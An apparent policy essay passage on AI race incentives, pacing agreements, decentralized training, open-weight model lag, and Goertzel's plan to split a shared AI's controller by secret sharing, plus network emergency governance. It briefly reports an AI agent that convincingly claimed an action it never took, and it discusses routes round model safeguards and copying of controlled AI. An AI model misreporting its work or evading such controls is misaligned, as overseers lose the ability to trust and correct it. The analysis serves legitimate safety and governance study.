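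Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant above the safety limit. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they could settle into either racing or pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research. Both would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival keeps racing would gain by slowing down for a while.

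Hidden progress makes pacing harder, even though information about rivals increases risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Their teams choose only once, so they can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can instead pace for as long as their rival does and start racing if it cheats. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. An inspection system might therefore work best if it confirmed that every laboratory was below an agreed limit without publishing how close each one was to the leader.

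Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much a race between more than two laboratories speeds up AI development. The model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. If one rule set the labs' research speed to maximise their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

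The reason is how much danger an extra month of delay has to remove before anyone accepts it. Under a common rule, this amount is r, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future gains. For each of N racing labs, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term contains N because a lab bears only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second reflects the prize it could take from its rivals. With r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5 and three labs, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

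In the main version of the model, the risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes in this version that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from stronger incentives to race.

If every lab published all its findings immediately, these incentives would disappear, because no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, labs keep some work private and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control, so it leaves out criminals who might use the findings.

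Gan's results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, the model cannot show that competition drives real labs to that speed. But it supports a more limited conclusion, that separate labs can race much faster than they would if they chose their speed together.

Other work challenges the idea that rivals are bound to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two countries to show how self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium. These arguments are most convincing when both sides think the danger is large. If one laboratory thinks it is small, that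 laboratory has a reason to race even when its rivals do not, and its optimism can determine how fast they all move, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

### The temptation to strike first

Fear of a rival can also lead a country to deploy an AI it considers dangerous. Suppose two countries each believe deployment has a 20% chance of causing a global disaster, and each expects the other to deploy next month. If one country waited, the 20% risk would remain, and its rival would get the benefits if all went well. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe likewise does not affect the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. This reasoning fails if a delay gives researchers time to make the system safer or persuades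 the rival to wait too.

A country might instead attack its rival's AI project. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Such an attack could be more tempting if it were likelier to succeed, or if the rival were likelier to gain decisive power without it. As a rough illustration, suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival gained that power, and 20 units through retaliation and destruction if it attacked. If the attack had an 80% chance of success, it would seem worthwhile once the country thought the rival's chance of otherwise gaining that power was above 25%. If the rival had spread its computers over many sites and the attack had only a 15% chance of success, it would never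 be worthwhile, because the expected benefit could not exceed 15 units, less than the 20 the country would lose by attacking.

Distributing computers can reduce the temptation to strike first, but distributing AI projects among more countries could increase it. This is because three rivals form three pairs that might fear each other, while ten form 45. A joint project would give its members less to fear from one another, as long as none of them could seize it.

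Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. This would work only if each side could recognise when the other was breaking the agreement, and a false alarm could start a war.

### The 2026 calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call openly for global coordination, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following month Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan's supporters wanted the move to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade rather than a year.

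At the end of July, more than 1,200 people who work on AI asked the American government to help build a plan to slow it down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. The open letter that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which had more than 1,300 signatures by September, asks the government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Agreeing on a pace would be a later step.

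Amodei made the case for "pacing the frontier" in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the phrase does not mean a halt, because most of those who signed the letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do and want to avoid only a far more extreme acceleration. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies that already lead.

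The clearest result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. More safety work could still reduce the danger, but labs may respond by racing harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. In the model, this happens when every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. If the labs also share a limit on speed, the risk falls to 4%.

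In this model, even a common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would cut the risk from 75% to 47%. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. A pledge by all the labs would be unstable without enforcement, since each could gain by speeding up again. An effective agreement would therefore have to cover every lab near the frontier and let outsiders check how fast each one is working. A race makes both harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race encourages secrecy and obstructs cooperation between the United States and China on safety research.

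An agreement among the labs could restore restraint without being democratic. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs and leaves out the customers who would wait longer for new services and the people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm. The public might want a slower pace than the labs would choose together, or a faster one for uses such as medicine. If a parliament set the limit, citizens would have a say and a lab could not withdraw when its rivals fell behind. But a national law would not bind labs abroad, so a country would still need an agreement with its rivals, and each government would need a way to check that the others were keeping it.

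## Whether dangerous capabilities can be kept inside a shared network

Governments could more easily check that their rivals were keeping an agreement on AI if the most capable models still came only from very large data centres. These sites are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a small city, and a few companies own most of them. They are a chokepoint, a scarce input through which outsiders can monitor or stop AI development. A chokepoint would also protect a shared network against forking, because a member who left with a copy of the network's AI would need a similar site to develop it much further. This protection fails if scattered machines can do the same work or if anyone can download a comparable model.

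### Does frontier AI still need giant data centres?

Developers normally train a large model on chips that sit close together, because the chips have to share updates to the model several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sharing a single update to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

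Engineers get round this by making the computers share less, and less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet:

1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything.
2. It divided its changes into blocks of up to 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each change took 12 bits to show where it belonged and 2 bits to show roughly how big it was.
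3. It saved most of what it had not sent and added it to the next round.

A full block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Sharing once every 30 steps raises the total reduction to about 4,400-fold.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the organisers also had to guard against cheats. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model's ability to predict text. It penalised participants whose work improved predictions more on random data than on the data they had been assigned, since they had probably copied somebody else's work.

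Covenant-72B correctly answered 67% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2, a model of almost the same size that Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023, answered 66% correctly. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests, but it was trained on only about half as much text. So an open network could roughly match what a large company had done nearly three years earlier.

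The run still depended on big suppliers. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres, and all exchanged updates through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare. Runs on more ordinary machines have been smaller. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, used thousands of processors in June, some from gaming computers. The resulting model had only 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence for the article's claim that every major objection to the approach has been overcome.

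Two larger projects are harder to assess. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, but it promised to publish the weights and test results only for a new version that it began training in March 2026. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network behind Covenant-72B. The network had just come through a governance crisis.

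Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each unit of text. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, is roughly 1,000 times higher. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that Stanford's Marin project planned a run of 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times as many as Covenant-72B, in one place on 11 large computer systems. It also reports that Marin published its code, data and failures as it went, so a project can be open without using scattered hardware.

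Training over the internet is slowly catching up with frontier training. Its largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculates that the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends continued, so not before 2031. Spreading a run across eight groups of computers instead of one also wastes about a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase in the number of groups wasted the same share, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single site.

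Finding enough computers may be harder than connecting them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and when Epoch AI made the comparison, the same investment in AI chips would have been enough to train a frontier model. But Bitcoin pays its participants well, and a decentralised AI project would have to offer a similar reward.

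Large companies can also spread a training run over several of their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by a community over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run using a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. A law that measured only the size of each site might miss such a run, but inspectors could still find a dozen enormous buildings with one owner.

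The chokepoint therefore still applies to the most capable models, but less and less to smaller ones. Goertzel expects Hyperon to remove it altogether because his preferred learning methods need less communication between machines. The training runs over the internet make it more plausible that ordinary server farms can train useful models, but they are no evidence that these farms can produce AGI.

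### How soon open-weight models catch up

A dangerous group doesn't need to train a model if it can download one that is good enough. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months in September.

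The newest figure is slightly lower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at the leading models on 3 December. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

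Open models are further behind in hacking. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

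The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Many people who download the largest models cannot run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for it lists at least 64 specialised chips. This requirement would stop a hobbyist but not a criminal gang, which could rent the machines.

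For a shared network, these releases are a more immediate problem than training over the internet. Even if nobody copies the network's AI, an outside developer may publish something similar within six months. The network can therefore keep an ability contained only if no one else is about to release it.

### Why Goertzel expects copies to fall behind

Goertzel fears that someone could clone part of a shared AI network, remove its beneficial goals and train the copy to pursue selfish or violent ones. His first reply is that the copy would soon be out of date. It would have the code but not the other participants, their reputations or the model of the world that they constantly update together. As more people joined the original network, it would improve faster and leave the copy further behind.

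Open-weight models give some reason for doubt, since companies with far more money and computing power have stayed only months ahead of them. More importantly, a copy can fall behind and still be dangerous. Suppose an AI can help cause a catastrophe once its capability reaches 40. If the network's capability rises from 100 this year to 200 next year while a stolen part stays at 50, the stolen part falls from half of the network's capability to a quarter but remains above 40 throughout.

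Goertzel's mathematical version of the argument accounts for this by requiring that everything an attacker could extract with a given budget and amount of time should together stay below the line. To achieve this, he wants to protect what he calls inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses the next step. Computers can easily carry out a logical step, but they are poor at choosing a useful one from a vast number. Hyperon would learn to choose from its experience in fields such as biology and finance, and the combined lessons should be more useful than those from any single field. The network would split inference control among many nodes by secret sharing and use it only through joint computation.

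### Secret sharing and joint computation

Secret sharing divides a piece of information among several people so that a minimum number of them can recover it together, while a smaller group learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The version in which any three of five people can recover the secret works because three points determine a parabola but two do not.

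Take 11 as the secret. Its owner picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

The arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do at 12, so 19 counts as 2. Each of the five members receives the value of f for their own number:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

The secret is the curve's value at x = 0. Members 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11, and any other three members can do the same with different multipliers. If members 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out only that the secret is member 3's share minus 3. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. The members can still recover the secret if any two shares are lost.

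Joint computation, which cryptographers call secure multiparty computation, lets people calculate with secrets without revealing them. If the members also share a second secret, 4, using the curve 4 + x + 2x², the first three receive 7, 14 and 8. Each adds their two shares, which gives 9, 0 and 5 after wrapping round. The same recipe as before gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 0 + 5 = 32, which wraps round to 15. This is the sum of 11 and 4, and nobody has disclosed either number. Members can also multiply secrets, but this takes extra rounds of messages, so complex calculations are slow. Danish farmers used joint computation in 2008 to set prices for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids.

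In Goertzel's design, nodes would jointly calculate only the next step of the AI's reasoning, such as which node to consult or how much weight to give a source. The complete controller would never exist on a single machine, so no one could steal it whole. To save computation, most of the other reasoning would run in the ordinary way. Which nodes must take part would depend on the task, as on Goertzel's ladder of approvals. He warns that a calculation may pass through many nodes but depend on only one. The protection therefore works only if the reasoning fails when a few of the nodes are missing.

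He also argues that this doesn't have to make the AI less capable, because there are many good ways to reason and the network can choose one that is hard to copy. That follows only if at least one of the best ways depends on many nodes, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

### The gaps in the scheme

Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining threat. An attacker could question the network for months and train another model to copy its answers, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had done this improperly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Goertzel would limit the number of questions, plant test tasks to catch imitators and keep the controller changing so that copies soon became outdated. But later changes to the original would not make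 a dangerous copy safe.

Someone could also fake the required group, a danger that Goertzel accepts. In the three-of-five example, a person who secretly owned three memberships could recover the secret at any time. So could a hacker who found a serious flaw in software that three of the members used.

Leaks are another danger. Engineers often record a program's activity to find faults, and a single readable record of the controller could undo all the protection. Such mistakes are easy to make, as OpenAI found with its shared software service.

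The network's protection against copying would be weakest at the start, before it had learned much that was worth splitting up, because most of its ability would be in parts that people could copy. If that early version made an unexpected jump in capability, people could copy the new capability before the protection was in place. Even a mature version would only prevent theft, not misuse by an authorised group.

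The scheme also depends partly on encryption to protect the shares and messages that nodes send one another. Even a superintelligent AI could not extract the secret from two shares, because Shamir's method does not rely on any unsolved mathematical problem, but the encryption usually does.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum-computer attack, found by one of its AI models, on two encryption standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attack has no practical use at present. Anthropic said in a statement that the result lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind both standards, though other results had raised its confidence in a related method (*Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, ETV Bharat, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further, saying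 "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed (*AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, The Standard). An attacker could record encrypted shares now and read them after a future breakthrough, when the stolen controller would be old but perhaps still dangerous.

Secret sharing and joint computation are well-established techniques. Most of what Goertzel wants to do with them is still a proposal, as his own account makes clear:

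| Part of the design | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Hyperon, the AGI framework | Runs on networks of powerful machines, but has not reached AGI |
| Knowledge store spread over many machines | Tools exist, and the team is debugging and expanding them |
| ASI Chain, the blockchain | The team is still introducing it |
| Split controller used through joint computation | A first draft of a paper, with much of the mathematics still to do |

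### Are Goertzel's systems easier to inspect?

Goertzel argues that people could see a dangerous change coming in Hyperon more easily than in a language model, whose goals they have to infer from its behaviour. People can read the chains of reasoning that Hyperon's logic engine produces and search its store of knowledge, and one of its learning methods produces ordinary computer programs. If the system recommended closing a water plant, an inspector could, in principle, trace the recommendation back to particular facts and rules.

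This is an advantage for single decisions, but it may not last as the system grows, because a person who can read each of a million steps may still not understand what they do together. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic, yet a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years. Hyperon also contains neural networks, and reading its other parts may not show a person what these networks have learned.

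The plan to prevent copying makes inspection harder still. Inspectors would most want to examine the controller, which would decide what the AI thinks about next, but the design ensures that nobody ever sees all of it. Goertzel proposes keeping records of each group's decisions and using cryptographic proofs that disclose only selected facts. Inspectors could use such a proof to check that the controller had followed an approved rule, but not to judge whether the rule was wise.

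Researchers could test Goertzel's claim by hiding the same faults in Hyperon and in a language model of similar ability, then counting how many faults independent inspectors find in each. Until someone does this, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about the design. Checking what an AI system did may matter as much as inspecting its reasoning. One reader of his essay described an AI agent that convincingly reported an action it never took. A separate program caught the error by checking whether the action had happened, without examining the agent's reasoning.

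### Should everyone have the same tools?

If a dangerous capability cannot be kept inside a network, the danger depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is unusually good at preventing its use. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains one. He imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and a few people among billions would have used one. Only extremely effective policing and global governance could have protected such a world, and he acknowledges that these powers could themselves lead to tyranny.

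In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, calls instead for "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and quicker vaccines. He argues that strong defences would let people live safely without a central authority watching everyone, as mountains once helped the Swiss to do. But in a 2025 follow-up, he also discussed an emergency measure that would use controls built into industrial AI chips to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He therefore saw a possible use for the hardware chokepoint, despite advocating decentralisation.

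Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI from most people. They expect restrictions to fail as models become cheaper to build. They also argue that restrictions would make everyone dependent on a few companies, so one failure would do more damage. They prefer to put defences where attacks arrive. For example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across many messages.

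Resilience works well against threats that defenders can survive and learn from, which include most misuse of AI. Bostrom's argument requires only one exception, an attack so destructive and so easy to carry out that resilience cannot be built in time. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will make such an attack possible, and software and biology suggest different answers.

### Software flaws and engineered pathogens

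The attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of wide access helping a defender. According to @IT, the company first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated, because an extortion gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. A closed model could also have helped if its developer had approved Hugging Face as a trusted defender beforehand.

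Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have limited time to repair flaws. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw today and open models can find it in four to seven months. A company that installs the repair within a month will be safe from attackers who use open models, but a hospital that needs nine months will be exposed for two to five. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag is shrinking and that AISI warns defenders will have less time to prepare. It also says that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open models. Naam expects defence to win eventually, but some hospitals may suffer badly before then.

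An engineered pathogen would give defenders much less room for error than a software attack. Engineers can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day and restore damaged files from a backup. The first widely tested Covid vaccines received approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and health services then had to vaccinate billions of people. Goertzel himself accepts that even the fastest collective response could not recall a pathogen after its release.

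An attacker with a capable AI can launch a software attack from a desk, but a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The RedMonk analysis reported by @IT raises this objection to Anthropic's warnings about open models, and it is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot alone could turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. But the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not prove that the models are dangerous, but the harm would be so large and irreversible that the uncertainty is a strong argument for caution. As with the unilateralist's curse, even a very small chance of success matters when many groups can try, and here some of them may want to do harm.

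Buterin's approach is valuable here too, because better ventilation, protective masks and early detection would help against many pathogens, including unknown ones. But deploying them widely would take years, while open models follow closed ones within months. A network could sensibly publish a tool for finding software flaws after giving defenders a head start, but restrict any model that seriously helped with making pathogens until these protections were in place.

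The network may not be able to release a model's software abilities without its biology abilities. A general model can be good at both, and anyone who downloads its weights gets both. The members would then have to judge the release by the model's most dangerous ability and offer the rest through a service they controlled. Engineers under attack would again depend on that service to identify them as defenders, and Hugging Face found in July that this can fail.

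## How long shared decisions take and how emergencies are handled

If a service wrongly refuses to help an engineer respond to an attack, one person with authority over the service can correct the mistake in minutes, but a vote of the whole network may not finish until the attack is over. The same delay protects the network when an attacker posing as an engineer asks for help.

### The cost of harm and the cost of delay

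The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If only a few have to agree, they will often do things that harm the rest. This harm becomes rarer as the required number rises, and it disappears under unanimity because anyone who expects to be harmed can refuse. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the number rises. The best rule minimises the total of the harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

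As a toy example, suppose that consulting k people leaves an expected cost of 100/k from harmful decisions, and that each person consulted adds a cost of c in delay:

total cost = 100/k + ck

| People consulted | Total cost when delay is cheap (c = 1) | Total cost when delay is expensive (c = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 125 |
| 2 | 52 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 145 |
| 10 | 20 | 260 |
| 20 | 25 | 505 |

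The total is lowest when one more person would prevent about as much harm as the added delay would cause. That is when 100/k² = c, or k = 10/√c, so the best number of people is 10 when delay does little harm (c = 1) and 2 when it does a lot (c = 25).

Urgency alone does not justify a small group, because an emergency often raises the stakes too. If the 100 in the formula became 2,500, the best number would be 10 even when delay is harmful. The right number of people therefore depends on the action. Disconnecting a suspect AI for an hour does limited harm if it is a mistake, while waiting could be disastrous, so one or two people should be able to do it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and can usually wait a week, so many people should have to agree. Goertzel's ladder, which requires the largest quorum for the gravest tasks, suits decisions about whether to allow something dangerous,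 but when something dangerous has already begun, the gravest cases should need the smallest quorum to stop it.

The straight line for delay in this example understates how long large quorums take. Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort needed to reach agreement to rise steeply near unanimity. If all ten members have to approve a decision, each can hold out for most of the benefit, whereas if any seven can approve it, the others can ignore a member who demands too much. Unanimity is slow even without bargaining. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of answering within a day, there is only a 35% chance that all ten do so, but a 99% chance that at least seven do.

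### How vetoes cause deadlock

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) how wide participation can lead to deadlock. A veto player is a person or institution that can block a change. Adding veto players makes change harder only if their wishes differ enough from those of the existing players.

Suppose laboratories now spend 10% of their computing power on safety, and all of them must approve a new figure. Each laboratory accepts any figure closer to its preference than 10% is.

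| Laboratory joining the talks | Figure it prefers | Figures it accepts | Figures that all so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| B | 40% | 10–70% | 10–30% |
| C | 30% | 10–50% | 10–30% |
| D | 12% | 10–14% | 10–14% |
| E | 5% | 0–10% | No change from 10% |

B and C make no difference, D leaves room for only a small increase, and E blocks any change at all.

Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on what happens to a model when members can't agree, which the network's founders can choose. The model could stay locked away until every member approves its release, or keep running until every member agrees to stop it. The founders can also let people take part without giving each of them a veto, for example by having the network hear evidence from a thousand people and letting a majority of nine elected members decide. The thousand would have an effective say only if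 they could remove members who ignored them.

### Two emergencies on decentralised networks

Compound is an online lending market governed by the holders of its COMP token. On 29 September 2021, a software change approved by 729,781 votes to 0 took effect. The change contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than intended. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that any repair would take at least seven days, because every change had to go through a review, a vote and a waiting period. The company that built Compound had adopted this procedure partly to give up its leading role in decisions.

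Within hours, a member proposed switching off the payments. Token holders approved the proposal by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' services. A different fix took effect on 8 October according to Compound (2021), or 9 October according to Blockworks. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 of the wrongly claimed tokens but still held about 200,000, worth about $60 million.

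The delay was meant to stop an attacker from rushing through malicious code. Such an attack succeeded the following April against Beanstalk, whose emergency procedure took only a day. A network can guard against both slow responses and rushed changes by allowing quick pauses but requiring a delay before the system is changed. Compound already had a small group that could pause some functions, such as borrowing, but the group had no power to stop payments of COMP.

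By contrast, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network on which volunteers trained Covenant-72B, says it halted all transfers on that network, Bittensor, 35 minutes after a theft began. The thief started emptying users' accounts at 19:06 UTC on 2 July 2024, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26 and says it cut off the computers that confirm transactions at 19:41. The thief took about 32,000 TAO, Bittensor's currency, worth $8 million.

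The foundation acted quickly only after money started to move. The thief had used a malicious program, disguised as official Bittensor software, that users had downloaded in late May. The halt also kept honest users from making transactions for more than a day, and none of them had voted for it.

The foundation could act so fast because it had not yet given up control. Bittensor's *Governance* guide of December 2024 describes a system in which foundation employees made proposals and a "Senate" of leading participants approved them by majority. According to Bittensor's 2026 guide, three keys held by the foundation control the most powerful operations, with no voting on the blockchain. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI projects, reports concerns about collusion in Bittensor's governance and describes the proposed remedies as unproven.

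Spreading control more widely would make another halt harder. Under Bittensor's roadmap, elected participants would confirm transactions, which would end the foundation's direct control. In June 2026, Taostats (2026) described a plan that would give a three-member panel seven days to act on each proposed change before a larger group reviewed it. A theft like the one in 2024 could be over long before this process finished, so Bittensor would need a separate emergency power.

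These two cases show that a network's emergency powers may differ greatly from its official description. For more than a week, Compound could not stop a known error, while Bittensor stopped within the hour because a small group could still halt it. The cases had different causes, so they cannot show how much damage delay usually does.

### Were democracies slower to respond to Covid?

The pandemic offers evidence from many more cases. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) examined when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies acted later than autocracies, and the most firmly established democracies were particularly slow. But once the threat of death became severe enough, many of them took the same measures.

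*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found a similar delay among OECD members, most of which are rich democracies. Governments largely followed one another, and the strongest democracies were the most sensitive to what other countries did. Copying can help a slow government catch up, but it also makes governments' decisions less independent.

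Later studies reached different conclusions about the delay. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) used daily data from 173 countries up to October 2021 and found that democracy made lockdowns later and milder. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023), a review, includes studies of 152 and 168 countries in which democracy had no clear effect on speed. In another study in the review, covering 125 countries, autocracies imposed stricter rules before their first case, but democracies caught up within a week of their own first case.

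Some of the delay may have had little to do with how governments make decisions. According to *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, less democratic countries acted earlier on average, but so did countries that were less prepared for a health emergency. The less prepared half acted an average of 10 days after their first case, compared with 22 days for the better prepared half. Governments with good hospitals and laboratories may have thought they could safely wait.

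In the early weeks of an outbreak, cases could double every three days, so a ten-day delay could mean ten times as many infections. The evidence is mixed on whether slower countries had more deaths. Some of the studies that Sorsa and Kivikoski reviewed link democracy to more reported deaths, and others do not. One found that countries with more transparent data reported more deaths, which suggests that secretive governments may have looked more successful than they were.

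Researchers can partly avoid this problem by counting excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. But *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* points out that the more reliable figures cover only 93 countries and under-represent poor countries, which are more often autocracies.

McMann and Tisch conclude that, with other factors held constant, democracies prevented more deaths per person than other countries. They attribute the difference to corruption, because corrupt officials undermined measures that appeared sound. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* found that a state's ability to carry out its policies mattered more than its accountability to citizens. The research as a whole suggests that many democracies were somewhat slower at first, but it does not show that this led to more deaths overall.

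This is only limited reassurance about AI. Governments had days or weeks to respond to Covid, whereas Bittensor's thief took $8 million within hours. Cabinets could also order a lockdown without a public vote, so the studies compare governments that already had emergency powers. A network that had to vote on every response could be much slower than any of them.

### Company pauses and laws in 2026

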